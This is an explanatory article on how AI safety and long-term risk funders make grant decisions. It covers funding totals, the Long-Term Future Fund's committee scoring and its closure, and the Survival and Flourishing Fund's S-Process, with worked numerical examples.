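# How Funders of Long-Term Risk Work Use Committees and Grant-Recommendation Software

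## Why funders share out grant decisions

Long-term risk work is research, policy work and training meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. The largest part is now AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing such harm. Governments and companies pay for some of this work, but much of it depends on private donors, a few of whom supply most of the private money. These donors rarely read every application themselves. They hire staff, appoint committees, give budgets to people they trust, or feed several people's judgements into software that calculates the grants.

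The funder is the person or body that supplies the money and has the final say over it. An applicant is a researcher or organisation that asks for funding. Evaluators judge applications for the funder and may be called fund managers, programme officers, recommenders or regrantors. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, divides an evaluator's work into two judgements: whether the project is worth doing, and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. An evaluator can be good at one and poor at the other.

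A funder can turn evaluators' opinions into grants in three main ways:

- One person chooses. A programme officer at a foundation does roughly this, and so does a regrantor, an individual who receives a budget from a donor and spends it at their own discretion.
- A committee votes or talks until it agrees. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund that small donors could give to, chose its grants of April 2019 by "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion", according to *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers' account of that round.
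- Software combines separate judgements. In the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses, each evaluator states what additional money would be worth to each applicant, and a program works out the grant sizes.

### Where the money comes from

The best recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs a website where people post AI safety projects and donors fund them. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates.

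| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker with several donors, chiefly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
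| SFF | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz's | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New multi-donor platform modelled on the S-Process | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast-moving multi-donor fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are approximate, partly because one funder sometimes gives through another and some dollars therefore appear in two rows. The 2025 total also leaves out Astralis, and Coefficient Giving's $409 million for that year includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding: $168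 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Using $351 million instead of $409 million lowers the 2025 share only to 69%. The 2026 share is less certain because the total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its AI safety grants. Without that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

The field looks even more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, according to Manifund, and part of the first Lightcone Commons round. There are many small funders (Manifund's grants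 database, Trace, tracks more than 800), but few could replace a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Its average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, compared with about $0.4 million at SFF.

More donors may enter the field. Kim expects a few thousand people to have money they can spend when Anthropic, an AI company, lists its shares, and expects a meaningful fraction of them to want to give to AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also planning for a wave of new funding, though it is unsure of the size and timing. It says staff time is the main limit on its growth. A new donor with $50 million and no staff has to choose almost immediately whose judgement to rely on.

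### Why a donor does not simply decide alone

The most obvious reason is workload, which was already visible in the first open competition for AI safety grants. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then an all-volunteer nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then announced a $10 million gift for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute set out to award about $6 million of it in a first wave. About 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015), and expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the review panel could fund more of them. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams, with about $7 million to spend over three years. That was roughly one applicant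 in eight and seven cents for each dollar requested. Permanent funds came later. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, started the LTFF in 2017, and SFF began in 2019 with money from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, while SFF still runs rounds.

Funders can hire people to read applications more easily than they can hire experts. Kim points out that the people best able to say what the field needs have usually thought about it for years and already hold demanding jobs in it, which they seldom want to leave. A funder may get a few days or weeks of their time, but not a full-time commitment. This gives funders a reason to use part-time evaluators, and to use several, because no part-timer covers everything from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside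 AI models) to export controls.

Funders also share out decisions because it is hard to tell who chooses grants well. A venture capital firm learns within some years which partner picked the successful companies. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by someone who kept a public list of these funders for several years, argues that AI safety funders get no such feedback, because the true result is whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well, and by then it is too late to adjust the grants. Open Philanthropy took a similar view of the 2015 winners. It planned to track their papers and talks but did not expect to be able to say with confidence how far the projects were succeeding.

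Evaluators learn whether a grantee wrote the promised paper and whether it was any good, and they turn people down on that basis, but they do not learn whether the paper mattered. A funder therefore cannot rank evaluators by results and keep the best one. One reason to spread the decision over several people is to reduce the risk of relying on the wrong one. This works only to the extent that the evaluators make different mistakes, and people who trained in the same few organisations may well make the same ones.

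### Marginal value

To decide how much to give a project, a funder needs to know its marginal value, which is the value of the next dollar given what the project already has. An evaluator's judgment that the project is excellent doesn't provide this. If V(x) is the value of giving an applicant x dollars, the marginal value is the slope of V at x. It usually falls as x rises. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the project can't exist without, and the fifth $100,000 might pay for better office space.

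Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two applicants. An evaluator scores successive blocks of $100,000 at 9, 5 and 1 for applicant A, and at 7, 4 and 2 for applicant B. A is the better project, and giving it all the money produces 15 points. Funding the most valuable remaining block each time (A's first, B's first, then A's second) produces 21. A vote on which project is better would not show this difference, which is one reason some funders ask evaluators for curves of how each project's value changes with funding, instead of rankings.

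Open Philanthropy reasoned in this way in 2015. Its staff attended the panel's final meeting and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its contribution, rather than those Musk's money would cover anyway. The terms of Musk's gift also mattered. It had to be paid out in equal yearly parts of $2 million, so a panel that chose any one-year or two-year projects would have struggled to spend it all. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could cover costs that Musk's could not.

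### Funging

The value of an additional dollar to a charity depends on what everybody else gives, and funders react to one another. If a foundation plans to give a charity $1 million and a smaller donor gives $100,000 first, the foundation may cut its grant to $900,000. The charity is then no better off, and the smaller donor has in effect added $100,000 to the foundation's budget for other things. People in the field call this "funging", from "fungible".

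A large donor can promise not to give less when others give more. One method is splitting, in which the large donor commits in advance to a fixed share of a charity's funding gap, so that each extra dollar from someone else raises the total by a dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that this promise only partly holds when an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. If the large donor's share is one half, a small donor's $100,000 this year shrinks next year's gap by $100,000, and the large donor then gives $50,000 less.

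Donors who try not to displace each other's gifts can also end up underfunding a charity they favour. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors with the same favourite charity. Each assumes the other will fund it and gives to a second choice instead, so the favourite gets nothing.

The problem arises with larger applicants. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, each of which had reason to ask what the others meant to give. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it was relatively likely that some of the competition's winners would have found money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it doubted that most of them would have, and it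 did not want a shortage of money to discourage good academics from entering a new field.

### Adverse selection

Suppose ten applicants each ask for $50,000, and a careful funder supports the best six. A new funder who then finds four promising projects seeking $200,000 in total is looking at the four that the first funder rejected. This problem is called adverse selection. The remaining projects are worse on average than they look, because better-informed people have already funded the best ones.

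Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, gives anonymised cases, mostly from work as an evaluator at the LTFF. One academic proposed a line of research, presented as new, that a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised as common. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, or faced credible accusations of plagiarism or faking data. Many of these projects later got funding elsewhere. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it too, but more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected it. The cases show that evaluators had information that later donors lacked, but not that the rejections were right. In one case, caution looks mistaken, because a second funder paid an applicant while Linch was still looking into some warning signs, and the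 worries proved unfounded.

An unfunded project may have been examined by nobody, or others may have rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that do not concern the new funder. Outsiders cannot tell which. Evaluators seldom publish their reasons, because these may include confidential information and a public rejection can hurt an applicant well beyond one grant. In the replies to Linch, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where funders could ask one another about applicants, and Linch said that something similar was in preparation. Another commenter, Yellow, objected that funders would then pass around one acquaintance's low opinion instead of each assessing the applicant independently.

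Having several independent funders makes both harmful projects and good but unusual ones more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one of five independent funders approves it is 41%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. But if each funder has a 50% chance of missing a very good, odd-looking project, all five will miss it only 3% of the time. Sharing information helps funders avoid the harmful project, but if they all end up deferring to the same opinion, they are more likely to miss the good one.

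Which error matters more depends on how bad the bad grants are. In the same discussion, Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, compared grantmaking to early investing in start-ups, where one huge success makes up for 99 duds. Jeff Kaufman objected that a start-up investor can lose only the stake, while a grant can pay for combative outreach or careless handling of dangerous information. Chen replied that if one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest nothing, funding all of them yields +600, so a funder can be less selective. If two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, the same policy yields −1,000. Chen's intuition is that the first case is closer to reality. Neither he nor Kaufman offered data on how grant outcomes are distributed, and such data are hard to collect without a clear measure of success.

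### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator recommends $100,000 for a project that will pay her housemate's salary. She may be right about the project, but the funder can't easily tell whether her recommendation reflects her judgement or her loyalty.

Funders' staff sometimes have close ties to applicants. When Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the 2015 grant, it disclosed that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and the organization's paid scientific adviser. Five applicants had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where an analyst who took part in the decision had worked and still held an affiliation. The director of another applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy.

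A funder could exclude everyone with such ties, but in a small field it would lose many of the people who know the applicants' work. Most funders therefore use disclosure and partial exclusion instead. In SFF's software, for instance, evaluators declare possible conflicts at the start of a round, and the other evaluators vote on who should stand aside, according to an SFF developer's reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*.

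Conflicts of interest also arise without any friendship. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute was both Open Philanthropy's partner in judging proposals and a charity asking it for money. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute's estimate had implied, and it attributed part of its communication trouble with the institute to this double role.

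Adding evaluators might help with much of this, since a colleague may know why another funder said no, or have no friends among the applicants. But each extra evaluator takes time from people who have little to spare, and a group may turn down an unusual project that one well-informed person would have backed.

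## The Long-Term Future Fund: a committee that votes

The LTFF had a single manager for its first year and a half. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched it as one of four pooled funds on its donation platform, EA Funds, and put Nick Beckstead, who was already a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, in charge. According to his statement for *EA Funds an update from CEA* (2018), the plan was for him to fund good projects that Open Philanthropy could not, without spending much extra time on it. He found fewer than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in the area grew quickly. Looking for more would have taken time from his work on much larger grants.

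The fund made one grant in its first year, of about $14,000. By April 2018 it held over $1 million, and people were complaining on the Effective Altruism Forum about the delay and the mismatch between CEA's advertising and Beckstead's plans. CEA's website led donors to expect grants to newer organisations, but Beckstead had written that he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals and would make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew.

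He gave away the balance in July 2018 and stepped down. He recommended successors who had more time and could not make most of their grants through another job. A commenter on CEA's announcement wrote that in Britain one person would rarely pay out such sums without a board vote.

CEA named five new managers that autumn in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*: Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. CEA expected a team to spend more time finding and checking grants and to publish fuller explanations of them. It also expected a team to bring more points of view and personal contacts, and to let more people learn how to make grants. CEA thought the largest risk was that the managers would fail to agree or fall into bad group habits, so it let each fund try its own way of deciding. The LTFF considered approval voting,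 in which each member marks every proposal they would accept. Grants would go out three times a year.

CEA called all this a pilot and left its Global Development Fund with one manager, Elie Hassenfeld, as "something of a control group". It was a weak control because Hassenfeld's fund gave to global health charities, which have far better evidence behind them than AI risk research does. Any difference in results could have come from the subject rather than the number of managers.

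### How an application became a grant

Suppose a researcher asked the LTFF for six months' pay to study deception in AI models. Under the fund's standard procedure, the request went through these steps:

1. The managers threw out applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. About 40% went at this stage.
2. The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, the lead evaluator.
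3. The lead evaluator read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant. They might also read earlier work, call references or ask an outside expert. They then wrote a short summary and gave a score.
4. The other managers read the summary and scored the application too.
5. The fund approved applications that scored above a threshold.

The Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that followed most of the same steps, has described the scoring in the most detail. Each manager without a conflict of interest scores the grant from −5 (it would do significant harm) to +5 (the strongest possible endorsement). The managers average the scores and approve the projects at the top. They discuss projects near a threshold of 2.5, and others only if somebody wants to argue for or against them.

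Here is how that rule treats four applications, with five managers and invented scores:

| Application | Scores | Average | Result before discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone mildly in favour | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | Rejected |
| The same, with one enthusiast | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.6 | Funded |
| Everyone strongly in favour | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Funded |
| The same, with one strong opponent | −5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.2 | Rejected |

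The enthusiast gets a project funded that the other four only mildly like, and the opponent blocks one that they like very much. Any manager who gives +5 can get a project funded if the other four average at least 1.875, while any manager who gives −5 will block it unless the other four average at least 4.375. The opponent has more influence because −5 is 7.5 points below the funding threshold, while +5 is only 2.5 points above it.

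A near-veto suits a funder that worries mostly about harmful projects, but it hinders one that hopes to find good but unusual projects. Discussion can soften the rule, since both split cases above fall close enough to 2.5 that the managers would talk about them. But managers can also exaggerate their scores to get the result they want. A manager who thinks a project deserves a 3 can give it a 5 if it is about to be rejected.

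The LTFF's managers also did not all mean the same thing by a score. Habryka told donors in December 2018 that he would ask whether an applicant's plan would work, given his own view of what mattered in the world, rather than rate applications on a simple rubric. He expected each of his colleagues to use different criteria. An average of their scores therefore mixes disagreements about the applicant with disagreements about, for example, whether AI matters more than pandemics.

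The managers used the score to decide whether to fund a project, and other rules of thumb to decide how much to give. They often offered a new individual grantee roughly 70% of what they thought the person would earn in industry. When the fund had more money, it mostly made more grants, not larger ones. So, unlike evaluators in the S-Process, the managers did not estimate an applicant's value at each level of funding. Linchuan Zhang, the manager who posts as Linch, described the nearest thing to a marginal calculation, a comparison he said he often made in his head. If a grant cost three times as much as a project at the threshold, he asked whether three such projects would be better. Written calculations were less common. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, guessed in 2023 that managers did them for 5% to 20% of grants.

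The threshold moved with the fund's income. Managers tried to show donors where it was by publishing disguised cases from either side of it, most recently in *The Grant Decision Boundary* in late 2024. One borderline case was a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research.

### The round of April 2019

The new committee's second round was much bigger than planned. Applications had been open for about a month when the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers reopened applications for two weeks, then used their mix of separate votes and discussion to choose which grants to recommend. The recommended grants totaled $923,150, about twice the average for a round in 2019 and 2020. CEA still had to check that each grant was legal for a charity and practical to pay.

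The managers published longer explanations of their choices than most funders do. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its explanation. This person is sometimes called the project's champion, meaning an evaluator who values it far more than the others do. Readers therefore usually got the case for a grant from the person most convinced by it, and learned about colleagues' objections only if the champion mentioned them.

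Some grants were easy to attack. One paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking, as prizes for about 650 medallists at two international mathematics olympiads. The champion considered three questions: what the book does to its readers, whether olympiad medallists are good people to give it to, and whether the applicants could carry out the plan. He answered the first from his own observations and his views about teaching people to reason. On the second, he argued that medallists are very able and young enough to change direction. He considered the third the weakest part of the case, because he did not know the applicants and nobody he trusted had strongly endorsed them. He was reassured that they were working with a team that had already printed the book in Russian, and he thought little could go wrong.

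Three more grants went to individuals doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. One manager recommended all three for nearly the same reasons: the research directions looked promising, and the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with the person. One of the three had co-founded a company with that manager, who disclosed this in the write-up. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to judge the work afterwards. An outsider would find it hard to tell from these explanations whether the manager had spotted unusual talent or simply funded friends and acquaintances.

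The managers admitted doubts that most funders keep to themselves. The manager who championed a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, for study before a doctorate in machine learning, said it was probably the grant he was least confident in and that he had not had time to look into the reviews of Lummis's work. He also recommended a grant to Tegan McCaslin for research on AI forecasting without having read much of that research, and said he would look much more closely if she applied again.

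Alexander Turner was a doctoral student who wanted to work on impact measures, which are ways of stopping an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka, his champion at the fund, thought this research very unlikely to solve the central problems, and had talked to other researchers who agreed. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how Turner went about the work, and because some researchers he trusted were excited about it. He wrote that without their support he would probably not have recommended it. The fund supported Turner several more times. In 2023 Habryka, still unexcited by Turner's choice of topics, recommended another $220,000 and said the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. That is some evidence that backing a person despite doubts about the topic can work, though the judgement came from the fund that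 chose the grants.

### From 34 grants a year to 263

CEA announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) that Wage would replace Fallshaw as chair. Asya Bergal took over in early 2021, when EA Funds chose new managers through a process that *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere, 2021) describes as private. She replaced the three yearly rounds with rolling applications. She thinks this helped the fund a good deal because it brought in projects that no other funder could consider. The change also brought in many more applications.

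| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3M | about $9.1M |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The grants stayed small, so when the money grew sevenfold, the number of grants grew nearly eightfold. The managers had other jobs and generally spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. Four people working ten hours a week would have had about 2.4 hours for each of the 878 applications, including interviews, references and voting. Guest managers helped, but they had to learn the job first, and Bergal found that she spent the most time on applications handled by the newest people.

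In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) blamed this arrangement for much of what had gone wrong and took a fair share of the blame herself. She argued that people working part-time outside their main job are hard to hold to deadlines, especially when nobody is formally their boss. Rolling applications made this harder because each had its own deadline, so managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks for a round. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The mean over the fund's whole life was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal told applicants with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

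The fund's managers had also largely stopped working as a committee and, for most applicants, acted more like individuals with a shared budget. By 2023, only one manager evaluated each application in most cases, and Bergal or someone else gave the decision a second look. She said the culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The scoring rule matters less under this arrangement, because an enthusiastic evaluator's score is no longer weighed against four others, and there may be nobody else in a position to notice a problem the evaluator missed.

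Hiring more people was the obvious remedy, but the fund had trouble doing it. Researchers in technical AI safety mostly wanted to keep doing research. Bergal was not sure that people doing good work should leave it for part-time grantmaking, and she thought this doubt made her a poor recruiter. Adding managers also meant more coordination, which one manager said in 2020 was the main reason the team stayed small. Bergal listed some bigger changes her successor might consider, including a full-time chair, a return to rounds, or turning the managers into independent regrantors.

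A former manager who replied to Bergal wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. They had found that managers had quite a lot of power but very little time, training or support. They had decided not to return to the fund after growing sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. This criticism is more serious than Bergal's, which was mostly about how the fund treated applicants. She saw no particular reason to think the grants had got worse. If managers were choosing mainly among people they knew, answering applicants faster would not have fixed that.

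Bergal also dropped the requirement to write detailed public reports, because the managers were too busy evaluating applications, and moved to a database of grants. Grantees could ask to be left out of it, and 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, did so in the 16 months from January 2022. These changes made the fund harder to judge from outside, but Bergal thought it was right to give up some public learning to make more good grants.

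### Income and track record

The fund's budget was always unpredictable. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its money in 2022, while Bergal both worked at Open Philanthropy and chaired the LTFF. The two organisations then decided to separate, and Bergal's departure was part of that separation. It came soon after the November 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to this kind of work. Applications rose because other funding had disappeared, and each decision became harder.

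The managers raised the funding threshold at the end of 2022. Under the higher threshold, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had already made that year. They still spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July they had $992,870 left. Open Philanthropy offered to give $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Meanwhile, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the projects that had cleared the threshold. Some of these applicants did not know, including one who had applied in April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. Parikh apologised for the missed emails.

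One problem with an unstable income is that the fund accepts a project in one month that it would refuse in another. Parikh estimated during one shortage that an extra dollar given then would do about 40% more good than one given a few months later. If that is right, the fund was rejecting projects during the shortage that were clearly better than ones it expected to accept afterwards. A reserve would have evened this out, but donors had given the money to be spent, and they had objected in 2018 when the fund left money unspent.

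Bergal viewed the fund favourably overall. It had made small grants to individuals when few others did, and it would consider almost any proposal at any time. She thought several of its grants were great, including those to SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events.

Other managers were less sure about some of these. Zhang had recommended $200,000 for Manifold in early 2022, mainly because he thought the three founders were a strong team that would go on to do useful things. He felt shaky about the grant at first and then very good about it. By June 2023 he was more confused about its value, because start-up valuations had fallen and the same $200,000 would have been worth much more to other projects by then. He was still broadly glad that Manifold existed. In 2023 the fund had no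 public figures on what became of people it had paid to study or retrain, although it had begun to look into this and hoped to involve outside evaluators.

### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF continued for three more years under Parikh. According to undated draft notes by Austin Chen and others, it went back to working in rounds at some point and had about five part-time managers. Since 2017 it had made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million.

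Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026) that he and the other managers were stepping back and had decided to close the fund instead of passing on its name. EA Funds, in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, describes the closure as its own decision. Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so new managers using its name would have started with a reputation they had not earned.

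Parikh also disagrees with the advice to hire full-time managers with less expertise. He accepts that full-time staff are better at handling many small applications. But he doubts that they develop the deep views needed to notice good ideas that are unpopular or overlooked, because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had relied on people who mostly did such work and made grants on the side. Those people now had other things to do that they thought were more useful, which is the weakness Bergal had described.

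His other reason was legal. He often liked grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics best, but they took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for CEA. He noticed that he had started to avoid considering some of them. He thinks CEA's caution was reasonable, but he did not want to work within it. Donors could not have seen this effect in the fund's list of grants, because the proposals affected never reached a vote.

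CEA has given the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a full-time team. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it with Parikh as an adviser, and EA Funds was hiring a full-time associate at the launch. The fund takes applications at any time and mostly backs people who are starting something new. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Biosecurity and nuclear projects now qualify only where they overlap with AI. Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports explaining representative grants, which would restore some of what the LTFF gave up under Bergal. The fund aims to answer applicants quickly but has not yet committed to a specific response time.

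For now, different people control the old money and the new. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its former managers will decide where about $2.8 million of this goes, mainly by taking part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, the S-Process platform that Habryka started. Lundin can make recommendations, but the former managers make the final decisions. The other $0.9 million, approximately, goes to the Transformative AI Fund as starting money. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but said it was a bigger problem that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people handing out the money.

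Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors on which funds to trust, does not think its good opinion of the LTFF carries over to the Transformative AI Fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity says it will still give the LTFF's managers their share of donations received before October, for a last round of grants in late 2026. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once Lundin's team has made enough grants to judge.

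## How the S-Process turns judgements into grant sizes

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka designed the S-Process so that several funders could rely on several advisers without handing control to any one of them. Critch researches extreme risks from AI, Tallinn supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Habryka was one of the LTFF's managers. The "S" stands for "simulation", after the program participants use. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the funders and six advisers, called recommenders, work on this program together over a series of meetings until they settle the grant amounts. The funders can still overrule the result.

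In the S-Process, each recommender controls a share of the money. They all spend in the same simulation, where the program chooses each recommender's next grant in light of what the others have already given. It would be simpler to give six recommenders a sixth of the money each to spend separately, but a charity they all liked might then get six grants, or none if each left it to the others. Voting would also be simpler, but a project that one recommender understands and the rest ignore would usually lose.

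The simulation also lets funders see the grants before they pay for them. Habryka told Chen that a funder can join a round, read the recommenders' reasoning and see where an extra $1 million would go. A funder who planned to give $2 million can then give $200,000 instead, or nothing. Habryka thinks this takes much less trust than setting up a foundation and hiring permanent staff.

### The 2021 round, step by step

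Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, was a recommender in the second half of 2021 and published a long account of the round. The other recommenders who made their names public were Habryka and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. The funders were Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and the Casey and Family Foundation. In its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for applications by 23 August and estimated that the round would give away $8 million to $12 million. The final list, in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), has 17 recipients and totals $9.6 million, about 92% of it from Tallinn.

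The round went like this:

1. Tallinn asked people he thought would be good recommenders whether they wanted to take part, then picked the group partly at random. He wanted a variety of outlooks and a mix of new and returning people.
2. The recommenders looked through the applications, then declared conflicts of interest and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it.
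3. Each recommender estimated how much good various amounts of money would do for each applicant, and entered the estimates as curves.
4. The recommenders looked into some applicants further, often by talking to them. Usually one person did this for a given applicant and spent only a few hours on it.
5. At the later meetings they discussed the applicants. The program pointed out where their curves disagreed, and they voted on which discussions would be most useful. They kept revising their curves until late in the last meeting, when the program locked them.
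6. The funders decided how much money should flow through each recommender, and the program simulated the spending.
7. The funders made final adjustments.

A recommender controlled each curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar, and the concavity. By default, the value fell in a straight line between the first dollar and the last, and changing the concavity bent that line. A recommender who thought most of the dollars an applicant requested were equally needed could make the value stay high for longer and then drop steeply.

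The list of applicants included a placeholder called "hold", and any money given to it went back to the funders for later rounds. A recommender who gave "hold" a value of 2 would stop making grants once no applicant's next dollar was worth more than 2. Mowshowitz found this value hard to set, partly because someone else would spend the money later.

The program simulated the spending in turns, one recommender at a time. On each turn, it gave $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant with the highest marginal value on the recommender's curves. It then moved $1,000 along every recommender's curve for that applicant, so that later turns used the applicant's updated marginal value. It repeated this until the money ran out.

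The funders also had curves, which showed how much they valued sending another dollar through each recommender. A funder who trusted one recommender more could start that person's curve higher, or let it fall more slowly. In 2021, the most money any recommender directed to applicants was about twice the least. The program locked recommenders' curves before they knew their final budgets, so their choices had to make sense with more or less money.

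SFF has changed the process over the years. In the 2019 Q4 round, participants used a spreadsheet and had some power of veto (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*). By 2021 a recommender's veto only kept a grant off the public list, and the applicant still got the money. The six recommenders agreed unanimously to give up this veto so that the list would be complete. Mowshowitz would otherwise have felt obliged to veto one grant, because people would assume he endorsed it. SFF later let recommenders object in public instead. Its 2023 list uses an asterisk for each recommender who wanted to disown a grant, although nobody did so in that round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). By 2024 the group had grown to twelve recommenders in three tracks (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

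### An illustration with two recommenders

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, are judging three applicants, X, Y and Z. All the curves are straight lines, so the next dollar to an applicant that already has x dollars is worth v(1 − x/L), where v is the value of the first dollar and L is the amount at which more money stops being useful. The numbers are invented.

| Applicant | A's curve | B's curve |
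| --- | --- | --- |
| X | v = 10, L = $200,000 | 0 |
| Y | v = 4, L = $100,000 | v = 5, L = $100,000 |
| Z | 0 | v = 8, L = $200,000 |

The funder gives each recommender $100,000. All of A's money goes to X, because even after that the next dollar to X is worth 5 to A, while the first dollar to Y would be worth only 4.

B starts with Z. After $75,000, the next dollar to Z is worth 5, the same as the first dollar to Y. The program then splits B's remaining money between Z and Y to keep the two values equal, so B gives about $89,000 to Z and $11,000 to Y in total.

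The funder could instead average A's and B's curves and spend the $200,000 as one pot. The average curves start at 5 for X, 4.5 for Y and 4 for Z. The money runs out when the next dollar to any of the three would be worth about 2.7.

| Applicant | Turn-taking | Averaged curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | $100,000 | about $93,000 |
| Y | about $11,000 | about $41,000 |
| Z | about $89,000 | about $66,000 |

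Y gets nearly four times as much under averaging as under turn-taking, although it is neither recommender's favourite. X and Z are each rated highly by one recommender and given no value by the other, so averaging halves the height of their curves. Y's curve keeps nearly all of its height because both recommenders like it. Under turn-taking, A's zero for Z has no effect on how B spends B's own money, which goes mostly to Z, and Y gets only what is left.

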